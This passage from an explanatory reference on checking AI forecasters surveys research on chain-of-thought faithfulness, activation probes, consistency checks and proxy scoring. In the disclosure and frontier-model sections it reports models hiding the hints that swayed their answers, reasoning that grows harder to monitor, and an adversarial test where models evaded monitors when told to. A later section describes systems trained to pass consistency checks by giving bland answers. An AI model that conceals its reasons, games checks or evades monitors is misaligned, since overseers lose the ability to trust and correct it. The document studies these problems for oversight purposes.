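The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model worked it out. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on questions that mostly test recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions that need several steps. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that other researchers have likewise found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task.

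Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations in the text appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's belief. A forecaster's visible change of mind may therefore be more trustworthy than a smooth argument for its first answer, though nobody has tested this on forecasts.

EF-32B's forecasts look more like the recall questions, though questions that require combining several forecasts or doing arithmetic could be different. Forced answers cost 50 to 70 times less than full runs, so a developer could cheaply find out which kinds of question depend on the reasoning. Outside users usually can't run this test, because asking for "just the number" does not stop a system from reasoning where they can't see it.

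### Reading the model's activations

Overseers with access to a model's internals can also read its activations with a probe. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a forecast would turn out right. They ran the forecaster once on each training question, recorded its activations, and had another model mark the answers right or wrong. They then fitted the probe's predictions to these marks, leaving the forecaster unchanged. They tried all of the forecaster's 36 layers and several ways of combining activations from across the text, and kept a probe at layer 21.

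The probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted forecasts into ten bins by probability, took the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that were right, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. In the invented record of forty forecasts in the first table of this reference, the only gap is 30 points on ten forecasts, so the calibration error is 0.30 × 10/40 = 0.075. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time.

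The probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it rated the right answer higher 75.6% of the time, against 75.8% for stated confidence. The probe did improve the scale, but a user can do that with less work by comparing stated confidence with past outcomes and adjusting it, much as Platt scaling adjusts the Bridgewater system's forecasts. In the study's separate mathematics test, on a model that the researchers had trained to be well calibrated, stated confidence adjusted this way had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The study doesn't report this comparison for forecasts.

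For an overseer, the probe is more interesting as a way to track how evidence affects the forecast. The researchers used a second probe to read the model's layer 20 activations before and after they removed or planted an article. In 83.6% of 1,792 cases, it correctly predicted whether the stated probability would rise or fall. It was also right in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, so the activations contained some sign of the shift that was missing from the written reasoning.

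Sarfati and colleagues report a rank correlation with the forecast change of 0.565 for the probe and 0.215 for the reasoning text. But the probe's figure includes the planted articles, while the text's covers only the removed ones. The probe was also run on the same forecasts whose probabilities had moved, so it could have picked up chance shifts as well as real ones.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggestion, to see when the hint changed the answer. They then trained probes to recognize those cases from the models' activations, using only chains of thought that did not mention the hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano reading the entire chain of thought. Probes applied at the end did better than GPT-5-nano.

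These results are limited because the models were small and GPT-5-nano is a weak reader by current standards. Probes also need labels. Mirtaheri and Belkin had them because they knew which hint they had planted, but Sarfati and colleagues needed thousands of resolved questions. Questions about 2040 have not resolved, so a developer would have to train a probe on shorter-term questions and hope it still works on long-term ones.

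A probe can detect that the model became less sure after losing an article, but not whether the article supplied a base rate, a date or somebody else's estimate. Tools for reading a model's internals also don't always help explain its behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested such tools on everyday prompts and found that they didn't improve explanations of how Qwen3-8B behaves with reasoning switched on. Eternis made its smaller forecaster from this model.

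### Disclosure in other reasoning models

The forecasting study builds on several years of similar tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to language models' prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Models at the time wrote out their steps only when asked. Later models were trained specifically to reason at length, and researchers wondered whether their explanations would mention such cues more often.

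Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of openness.

Young repeated the test on twelve open models in 2026, and the share of honest cases ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The training method and model family predicted honesty better than size did. A vendor that swaps the model inside its forecaster should therefore rerun the tests, even if the new model is more accurate. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points.

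All these figures concern the chain of thought, which users often cannot read. Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compared it with the answer that users see. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, keywords related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS 120B's 819 visible answers mentioned the hint, although 93% of its chains of thought did. Keyword matching can miss paraphrases, but the gap is large. If forecasters behave similarly, reading the chain of thought would reveal much that the delivered rationale omits.

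How a model receives information can also affect whether it discloses using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views. The signs were either in the user's message or in identical text returned by a tool, as if the model had looked it up. Every model was less likely to record its decision to tailor the answer when the text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

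This is a reason for concern because AI forecasters get most of their evidence from search tools. But the cues were users' preferences rather than facts about events, and a model may report the two differently. The result applies more directly to a forecaster that can read a user's email or notes, which could shift its forecasts toward the user's beliefs without recording that it did. A user can test for this by asking the same question from an account with no personal data.

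Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some gave coherent arguments for "yes" both times. This happened in up to 13% of cases for ordinary models of the time, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The same Claude model did poorly on the hint tests in Chen and colleagues' study, which shows how much a faithfulness score depends on the test.

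### The newest frontier models

The most capable models of late 2026 appear harder to check through their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published on the subject. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, but less of it in its more powerful models.

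*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) offers similar evidence. It found that Astra chooses a correct line of reasoning earlier than other models, handles elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. A forecaster that works this way might never write down the base rate or its first rough estimate.

OpenAI also reported that, in an adversarial test, models of this class could evade its monitors when instructed to, though it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. A forecaster has no obvious reason to conceal which article changed its forecast. It is more likely to leave out that step because it no longer needs to write it down.

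Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each needing its own test. The model may invent reasons for an answer it has already chosen, which testers can expose by planting cues. It may need the time spent writing but not the content, which testers can check by cutting or altering the text and seeing whether performance falls. Or it may encode information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning lowers performance. None of the three developers publishes a full set of these tests, and their methods differ too much for direct comparison. A company that builds a forecaster on one of these models therefore can't rely on the developer's documents to determine whether the forecaster's reasoning is faithful.

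### How much a failed test shows

A model can settle on a forecast early and still base it on the evidence it cites. In the forced-answer test, the articles were still in the prompt, so EF-32B had read them before it answered. The smaller model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. These figures suggest that it picks its answer out of the articles while reading. If so, its written reasoning may accurately describe evidence it had already used. The forced-answer test shows that the model didn't need the written steps to reach its forecast, but ablation is needed to test whether the forecast depended on the evidence.

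Text similarity is also a crude measure of whether reasons changed. Suppose a rationale cites 60 votes for a bill before an ablation and 50 after it. Almost every word is the same, but the argument has reversed, because ending a filibuster in the US Senate takes 60 votes. An evaluator relying on a similarity score could count this as a silent case. Two rationales can also make the same argument in almost entirely different words. A better method is to have a reader who doesn't know which runs had the article list the claims in each rationale and mark whether each claim raises or lowers the forecast.

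Human experts might do no better. Psychologists have found that people often can't tell what shaped their judgments. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favored the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. In later experiments on choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

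These findings are a good reason not to hold AI forecasters to a standard that human forecasters have never met, but they don't make unfaithful reasons any more useful. They suggest relying less on self-reports from either kind of forecaster. With an AI forecaster, a user can instead remove an article and run the question again for $8 a run, which isn't possible with an analyst who has already read the article.

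Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, draws a stricter conclusion. The paper is about language models that explain people's decisions, but its argument also applies to models that explain their own forecasts. Wang argues that a model can be credited with predicting accurately and with producing plausible reasons, but that neither earns it any credit for explanation. A system could do both by making a good prediction and then inventing a plausible story for it. To be credited with explanation, a model has to pass a test that such a system would fail.

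The best evidence that models can pass such a test comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict each one's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The explanations produced 11 to 37% of the largest possible improvement in these predictions. They also helped more than explanations that outside models wrote for the same answers, even when the outside models were stronger, which we would not expect if the original models were only inventing plausible reasons.

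A rationale can also help another model improve the forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model that adjusted another model's forecasts improved them by 9.3% with access to the original reasoning and by 2.7% without it. So the reasoning contained useful information that the probabilities lacked. By Wang's standard, this doesn't make the reasoning an explanation, because a well-informed storyteller could have supplied the same facts.

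A user can apply Wang's test to a particular forecaster by asking a separate language model to predict whether each of 100 ablations with known results raised the forecast, lowered it or left it unchanged. Suppose this model is right 60 times without the forecaster's rationale and 72 times with it. The rationale then accounts for 12 of the 40 possible extra correct predictions, or 30%. Next, the user can have another model write its own rationale from the question, the articles and the finished forecast, and repeat the predictions with that one. If the predictions are again right 72 times, the forecaster's rationale adds nothing that another model couldn't make up from the same material, and the user should treat it only as a list of facts to check.

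## Checking forecasts against one another before outcomes are known

An ablation tests one forecast at a time. Comparing forecasts on related questions can expose other errors before the outcomes are known. If a system gives an event a 30% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one of the numbers is wrong. These consistency checks work as well for forecasts about 2040 as for forecasts about next week, but a forecaster can pass all of them and still be inaccurate.

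### The laws, and how to bet against a violation

These are the main checks, where A and B are any two events:

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |
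| Deadline | P(A by 2035) ≤ P(A by 2040) |

The overseer should ask each question in a separate session, because a model that sees two related questions together can make the answers match. The resolution criteria must also fit the probability rule being checked. For example, if a question might be canceled for lack of data, the chances of "yes" and "no" can properly add up to less than 100%.

Betting shows why a violation is an error. Suppose the forecaster gives P(A) = 0.30 and P(not A) = 0.60 and has to trade at those prices. A bettor pays 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A happens and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the bettor spends 90 cents and collects $1 whether or not A happens.

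Suppose P(A) = 0.30, P(B given A) = 0.50 and P(A and B) = 0.22. The first two numbers imply that P(A and B) should be 0.15. A bettor can sell a $1 bet on both events for 22 cents and spend 15 cents of that on a bet that returns 50 cents if A happens. If A doesn't happen, the bettor owes nothing and keeps the remaining 7 cents. If A happens, the bettor puts the 50 cents on B at the stated price of 0.50. If B then happens, this bet returns the $1 the bettor owes. If B doesn't happen, it returns nothing but the bettor owes nothing, so the profit is 7 cents in every case.

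A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts allow a Dutch book exactly when they break the laws of probability.

### Measuring a violation

At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat these bets without limit, so the total profit would say nothing about how serious the violation is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solve this by letting the price move as the bettor buys. Moving a price from *f* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) if it doesn't. Their arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For a forecast *p* that an event will happen and *q* that it won't, the measure is

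−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 30% and 60% fall 10 points short and get an inconsistency score of 0.011. The paper counts a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about the score for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The same 10-point gap produces a higher score near the extremes, so forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057.

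The second example scores only 0.008 and so passes, although 15% and 22% could easily lead to different decisions. Users should set their own tolerance based on how large a difference would matter to them.

Paleka and colleagues built the tests from 242 questions on forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o turned these into negations, paraphrases and combinations. A model ranked possible pairs by relevance, and the researchers kept the most relevant to avoid combining unrelated questions, such as ones about SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected questions that lacked the intended logical relationship. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

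### Do inconsistent forecasters make worse forecasts?

In the 2024 tests, forecasters whose predictions were less consistent were usually less accurate. The conditional check was the best indicator of accuracy. Across forecasters, its violations correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check was much less reliable, at 0.60 and −0.36, and all ten checks together gave 0.62 and 0.49. Some of the relationship between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability, since error rates on a test of academic knowledge also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

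The models in those tests, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, are long out of date, but newer models show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against each model's forecasts. This profit equals the least that the most-changed forecasts would have to move to make the whole set consistent. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking by Brier score, although some models may have seen the returns in training.

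The same method works before outcomes exist. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the violations rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 points. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made its next-day forecasts less consistent, by about ten times in the worst cases. Users should therefore leave such remarks out of their questions, except when adding them deliberately as a further test.

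Inconsistency can also identify weak answers from a single model. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as the track records of several news sources, and tested whether their answers obeyed the law of total probability. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed on average by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points from the values implied by their other answers. For every model, the answers with large gaps had at least twice the error of those with small gaps. This is partly automatic, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be near the truth.

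A large gap between a model's direct answer and the value calculated from its other answers doesn't show which to trust. The calculated value was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting a question into parts and multiplying the answers is therefore a good way to test a forecast, but the result often shouldn't replace it.

### Forcing forecasts to agree

Even if inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, removing the inconsistency may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the consistent prices that the bettor would leave behind, which would be about 35% and 65% for the 30% and 60% pair. The adjusted forecasts did better on the check that the researchers had targeted, but not reliably better on other checks or in accuracy.

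Adjusting the forecasts to 35% and 65% lowers the average Brier score over the two questions by only 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set can never make their combined score worse. But a user usually cares about one of the questions, and the score for that forecast can get worse. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecast's score worsens from 0.09 to 0.1225.

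*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compared several adjustments in 2026. The forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions, along with related questions that another model had written. Before adjustment, its forecasts for an event and its negation missed a total of 100% by 22 points (the square root of the average squared gap). Its forecasts for three or more options, exactly one of which had to happen, missed that total by 47 points.

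| Adjustment | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

The first column shows the change in the Brier score and the other two show changes in violations, so negative numbers are improvements. GPT-5.1 became perfectly consistent when asked, but less accurate. The trained model did best, but its lead in accuracy over the mean of ten runs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). A version trained without a penalty for inconsistency was just as accurate, so most of the gain seems to come from learning to use the forecaster's reasoning, and little from consistency.

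Platt scaling, which improved the Bridgewater system's accuracy, made these forecasts less accurate and, on most measures, less consistent. Platt scaling alone can make a consistent set of forecasts inconsistent. For example, it changes three options at 33% each to 23% each, which total 69%. A cap on extreme forecasts can also cause inconsistency, because forty candidates at a minimum of 3% each total at least 120%. An overseer who finds totals like these should ask the vendor about final adjustments before concluding that the model's reasoning is at fault.

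### Updates that can be predicted

Consistency also applies to one forecast over time. A forecaster that expects to give an event a 12% chance next month should give it a 12% chance today. A rational forecaster's present forecast therefore doesn't indicate which way its next update will go.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. For many forecasts, they took the present belief *b* and the next change Δ*b*, and fitted a straight line:

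Δ*b* = *M* × *b* + constant + error, with *M* = Cov(*b*, Δ*b*) / Var(*b*).

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and for a rational forecaster it is zero on average. If forecasts of 20, 40, 60 and 80% change by −3, −1, +1 and +3 percentage points respectively, *M* is 0.10. A positive score means that beliefs become entrenched, with high forecasts tending to rise and low ones to fall. A negative score suggests overreaction, with forecasts tending to move back toward the middle.

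He et al. applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. GPT-4o read the chains of thought and estimated the model's belief at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in all 18 combinations of model and prompt, and significantly so in 15. The average score was 0.037, which means that a forecast that starts at 80% gains about 2 points more per step than one that starts at 30%.

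Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. But the models were weak forecasters, and on the study's fitted line, a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to accuracy worse than answering 50% every time. The models also received no new evidence between steps and were only reasoning.

Measurement noise distorts the score because a forecast that is too high by chance will probably be lower next time, which looks like overreaction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a rational forecaster will score about −*σ*²/(*V* + *σ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of the noise and *V* the variance of the true beliefs. If the standard deviation is 25 points for the true beliefs and 6 points for the noise, the score is about −0.054. Because independent noise lowers the score, it can't explain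 He and colleagues' positive scores, and it may have made entrenchment look weaker than it was.

The correction uses the belief from one step earlier, *b*₋₁, whose noise is separate:

corrected *M* = Cov(*b*₋₁, Δ*b*) / Cov(*b*₋₁, *b*).

This correction moved the score for a simulated rational forecaster from −0.035 to 0.002. Even after the correction, Akke and colleagues found that five frontier models overreacted to new results when choosing laboratory experiments. Models may become entrenched when they reason alone and overreact when data arrive, but the two studies used different models and tasks. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models often handled news about world events badly and sometimes moved their forecasts in the wrong direction. It used the human crowd's forecasts as a stand-in for the right answer.

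This test needs many updates. If updates have a standard deviation of 5 points and forecasts have a standard deviation of 25, reliably detecting a score of 0.037 takes about 230 independent updates. The sample must include questions that have resolved, or a rational forecaster would look biased. If a year passes without the event, a 7% forecast that it will happen by 2040 should fall to about 6.5%, because less time is left. The rare cases in which the event happens early balance these declines.

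Someone following a single question can add up the squared changes in its forecast. For a rational forecaster that starts at 7%, the expected total until the question resolves is 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.065. Akke and colleagues point out that noise inflates this total too. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, monthly reruns over 14 years would add about 0.134, twice the total expected from real news. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives a formal test that needs only the revisions to a forecast, not the outcome.

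### When to average and when to stop

Random variation can look like a contradiction. Suppose a forecaster's answers are right on average, but single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. For an event near 50%, its probabilities for the event and its negation will add up to a total at least 10 points away from 100% about 16% of the time, and the forecaster will fail the arbitrage threshold.

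Averaging several runs separates noise from real disagreement. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs cut the squared negation error by 76%. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the error due to noise, so if these runs were independent, noise accounted for about 85% of the negation error. For sets of three or more options, averaging cut the error by only 21%, so most of that error persisted across runs. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, which is why Andrews and Sarkar gained little from averaging its answers.

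Rewording the question is a stronger test than repeating it. In Potash's study, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging across wordings would reduce them. Gemini's mostly persisted, so averaging would make its answers more stable but still wrong.

A sensible rule is to ask each question at least three times, in different words, and check whether the averages are consistent with one another. If they are, the user can use them. If an inconsistency remains and would change the user's decision, the user should stop relying on that forecast until someone finds the cause. The user should stop even sooner if, for example, the system gives an event and its negation 80% each, because it has probably misread a question. If only the conditional checks fail, the user can keep the ordinary forecasts and drop the conditional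 ones.

### What a pass is worth

Consistent forecasts can be useless. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks. A forecaster that copies historical frequencies from one table can pass every check in the list above without using any information about the case at hand. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster that never changes its forecasts gets a perfect Martingale Score of zero.

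Developers can also train a system to pass these checks. If they reward consistency alone, the easiest way to pass may be to give bland answers, so Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that the system is likely to fail. Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast and then ran the 2028 checks. Violations fell by 75% for conjunctions and 33% for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for negations.

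Passing the test is also weaker evidence if the vendor reconciles related forecasts before delivering them, as FutureSearch does. The overseer should switch that step off during the test.

### A small battery for the colds question

Here are invented results for the forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040. The user first rewrote the question to name a data source and count missing data as "no".

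| Question | Average of three runs | Check against the first forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections halve by 2040 | 7% | | |
| Infections do not halve by 2040 | 91% | The two add up to 100% | 2 points off; noise |
| Infections fall by 50% or more by 2040 | 8% | Equal | 1 point off; noise |
| Infections halve by 2035 | 6% | No higher | Passes |
| The project has a product on sale by 2033 | 50% | | |
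| Infections halve by 2040, if it does | 24% | 50% × 24% is no higher | 12% against 7%; fails |

The forecasts pass the deadline check, but the 6% is still suspicious. In its rationale, the forecaster expected the first products between 2031 and 2033, which leaves little time to halve infections by 2035. Yet it puts almost all of its 7% before that deadline.

The last check is a real failure, because the chance that a product arrives and infections then halve can't be higher than the chance that infections halve at all. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 5-point gap is nearly four standard errors, so more runs are unlikely to close it. AI forecasters have a poor record on conditional questions, which is a reason to suspect the 24%, but the direct forecast could also be wrong if it gave too little weight to the project.

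The next step is to compare the two sets of reasons. The conditional runs might assume that people will use a nasal spray once it is on sale, while the direct runs assume that most people won't use one for a mild illness. The user can then look for evidence about how many people would use the spray, and run both questions again with that evidence included. A donor who would fund the project at 12% but not at 7% should wait for the new results. A donor who would make the same choice at either number can decide without them. At $8 a run, the full set of runs costs $144.

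## Scoring slow questions before they resolve

Consistency checks can show that two forecasts conflict, but not which is closer to the truth. Normally outcomes settle that. The forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040 has to wait fourteen years for its outcome. By then the vendor will have replaced the model many times and the donor will have spent the money. An overseer who wants feedback sooner needs a proxy score, which compares the forecast with a stand-in for the missing outcome. Each stand-in needs its own assumption:

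| Stand-in | What the score assumes |
|---|---|
| Related events that resolve soon | Skill on those events carries over to the long question |
| A later forecast of the same event, such as next year's market price | The later forecast is right on average, whatever the earlier forecaster said |
| Other forecasters' answers today | Their mistakes are independent |

### Early indicators

An early indicator is an event that resolves within about a year and should change the long forecast. Here are three invented indicators for the colds question, set in December 2026:

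| Indicator | Deadline | Chance it happens | Chance infections halve by 2040 if it does | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency starts a routine count of respiratory infections | June 30, 2027 | 40% | 8.5% | 6% |
| Five states set air-cleaning standards for schools | September 30, 2027 | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| A nasal spray halves infections in a large randomized trial | December 31, 2027 | 10% | 25% | 5% |

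Each row passes the total-probability check. For the spray, 0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 5% = 7%.

The chances in the third column get ordinary Brier scores by the end of 2027. If the count begins but the other two events don't happen, the three penalties are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.137. In the last two columns, the forecaster commits to how it will revise its forecast for 2040. If the spray trial succeeds, that forecast should rise to about 25%, and the overseer can rerun the question to see whether it does. A new forecast of 10% would mean that the forecaster had misjudged either the trial or its link to the 2040 outcome. A new forecast of 25% would show only that the forecaster had revised its forecast as it said it would, because nobody can check the link before 2040.

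The table also shows that a year of indicators resolves little of the uncertainty. If an indicator has a chance *r* of happening and its two conditional forecasts differ by *d*, the expected squared change in the 2040 forecast is *r*(1 − *r*)*d*². This is 0.0036 for the spray trial, 0.0004 for the air-cleaning standards and 0.00015 for the count. The total expected by 2040, calculated earlier, is about 0.065, so the three indicators together resolve about 6% of the uncertainty if they are unrelated, nearly all of it from the trial. An overseer choosing indicators should calculate this number for each candidate, because the events that are easiest to follow may have almost no bearing on the long question.

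Three outcomes are far too few to measure skill, but AI agents can now write enough questions to supply hundreds. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch used agents to draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 source texts. Of those questions, 1,499 passed checks for quality, ambiguity and duplication. Five hundred of the texts were rationales for forecasts of companies' revenue in 2030 and 2035, and the agents turned them into questions that resolved within about three months. An overseer could do the same with the rationale for the colds forecast.

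Other agents then looked up the outcomes. An expert who checked 100 of them found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have canceled. That accuracy is good enough for most purposes but not for rare events. If the agents wrongly record 2% of non-events as having happened, events with a true rate of 1% will appear to happen about 3% of the time.

Little is known about how well skill on indicators predicts skill on the long question. By the formula used earlier for rationale quality, even a correlation of 0.3 would give the forecaster with the better indicator record only a 60% chance of being better on long questions. ForecastBench's three-year outcomes should give a first estimate of the correlation, but a three-year question about a data series is very different from a fourteen-year question about medicine.

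### Later forecasts as interim truth

ForecastBench has a milder version of the same problem, because some of its market questions stay open for years. In its original paper, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast on an open question by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast from the day before. When the question resolved, they used the real outcome instead. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

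Call the original forecast *f*, the later crowd forecast *c* and the outcome *y*. If the crowd is well calibrated and its remaining error has nothing to do with *f*, then on average

(*f* − *y*)² = (*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasters by their distance from the crowd gives, on average, the same order as ranking them by real outcomes. Using distance also removes the luck of the final outcome, so the ranking can stabilize after fewer questions.

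The ranking can go wrong if the crowd's error is systematic. Suppose the crowd says 20% and the true chance is 10%. A forecaster who says 10% gets an interim penalty of 0.01, and one who agrees with the crowd gets zero. Their expected Brier scores at resolution are 0.09 and 0.10, so the interim score ranks them in the wrong order. Over many questions, such errors cancel out if the crowd is too low as often as it is too high, but not if it always overestimates the chance of dramatic change.

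Copying the crowd also scores well on slow questions. If the crowd's forecast for 2040 moves from 7% to 8% in a year, a system that copied the 7% gets a penalty of only 0.0001. The original rules filled in the crowd's forecast when a system skipped a market question, so a missing answer to a slow question could score very well for years.

A better test is whether the crowd's estimate later moved toward the forecaster's. Suppose the crowd's estimate was 7%, the forecaster's was 12%, and a year later the crowd's is 10%. The forecaster's squared distance from the new estimate is 0.0004 and the crowd's original squared distance is 0.0009, so the forecaster was closer to where the crowd ended up. A forecaster that copied the crowd's original estimate could only tie, because both distances would be the same.

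Comparing the forecaster with the crowd is fair only if the forecaster didn't influence the crowd. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted toward what language models would have said, with a correlation of 0.20, but movement toward the actual outcomes explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its estimate, and its second reading of the crowd came just months after the launch. It therefore offers little reassurance about 2026, when AI systems hold some of the top places on Metaculus.

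Comparing a forecaster with its own later forecasts would be worse still, because a system that never changed its mind would score perfectly.

### Scoring against other forecasters

Nobody trades the colds question, so there is no crowd forecast to wait for. The remaining stand-in is what other forecasters say now. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this is legitimate. On the Brier scale, the penalty is again (*f* − *c*)², where *c* now combines the peers' forecasts. If the true chance is *q* and *c* is right on average, the expected penalty is

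(*f* − *q*)² + the variance of *c*,

which is lowest when *f* equals *q*. If *c* is too high by an amount *b*, the lowest penalty goes to a forecast of *q* + *b*, so the score favors forecasters who share the peers' bias.

Witkowski and colleagues averaged the peers' forecasts and then squared the odds of that average, which pushes it away from 50%. People with separate evidence who agree should be more confident together than each is alone. In their example, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and two people each privately see a different flip. If both see heads, each alone should give the next flip a 68% chance of heads, but their combined evidence supports 76%. If both saw the same flip, the forecast should stay at 68%.

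On the colds question, which forecasters score well depends on whether the proxy is the plain average or the average with its odds squared. The two AI systems forecast 7% and 8.8%, and the midpoint of the human superforecaster's range was 7.5%. Their average is 7.8%, and squaring its odds gives 0.7%. Scored against 0.7%, a forecaster who said 1% would beat all three. But the three could draw on much the same public record, which is closer to sharing one piece of evidence than to each having separate evidence, so the plain average is easier to defend.

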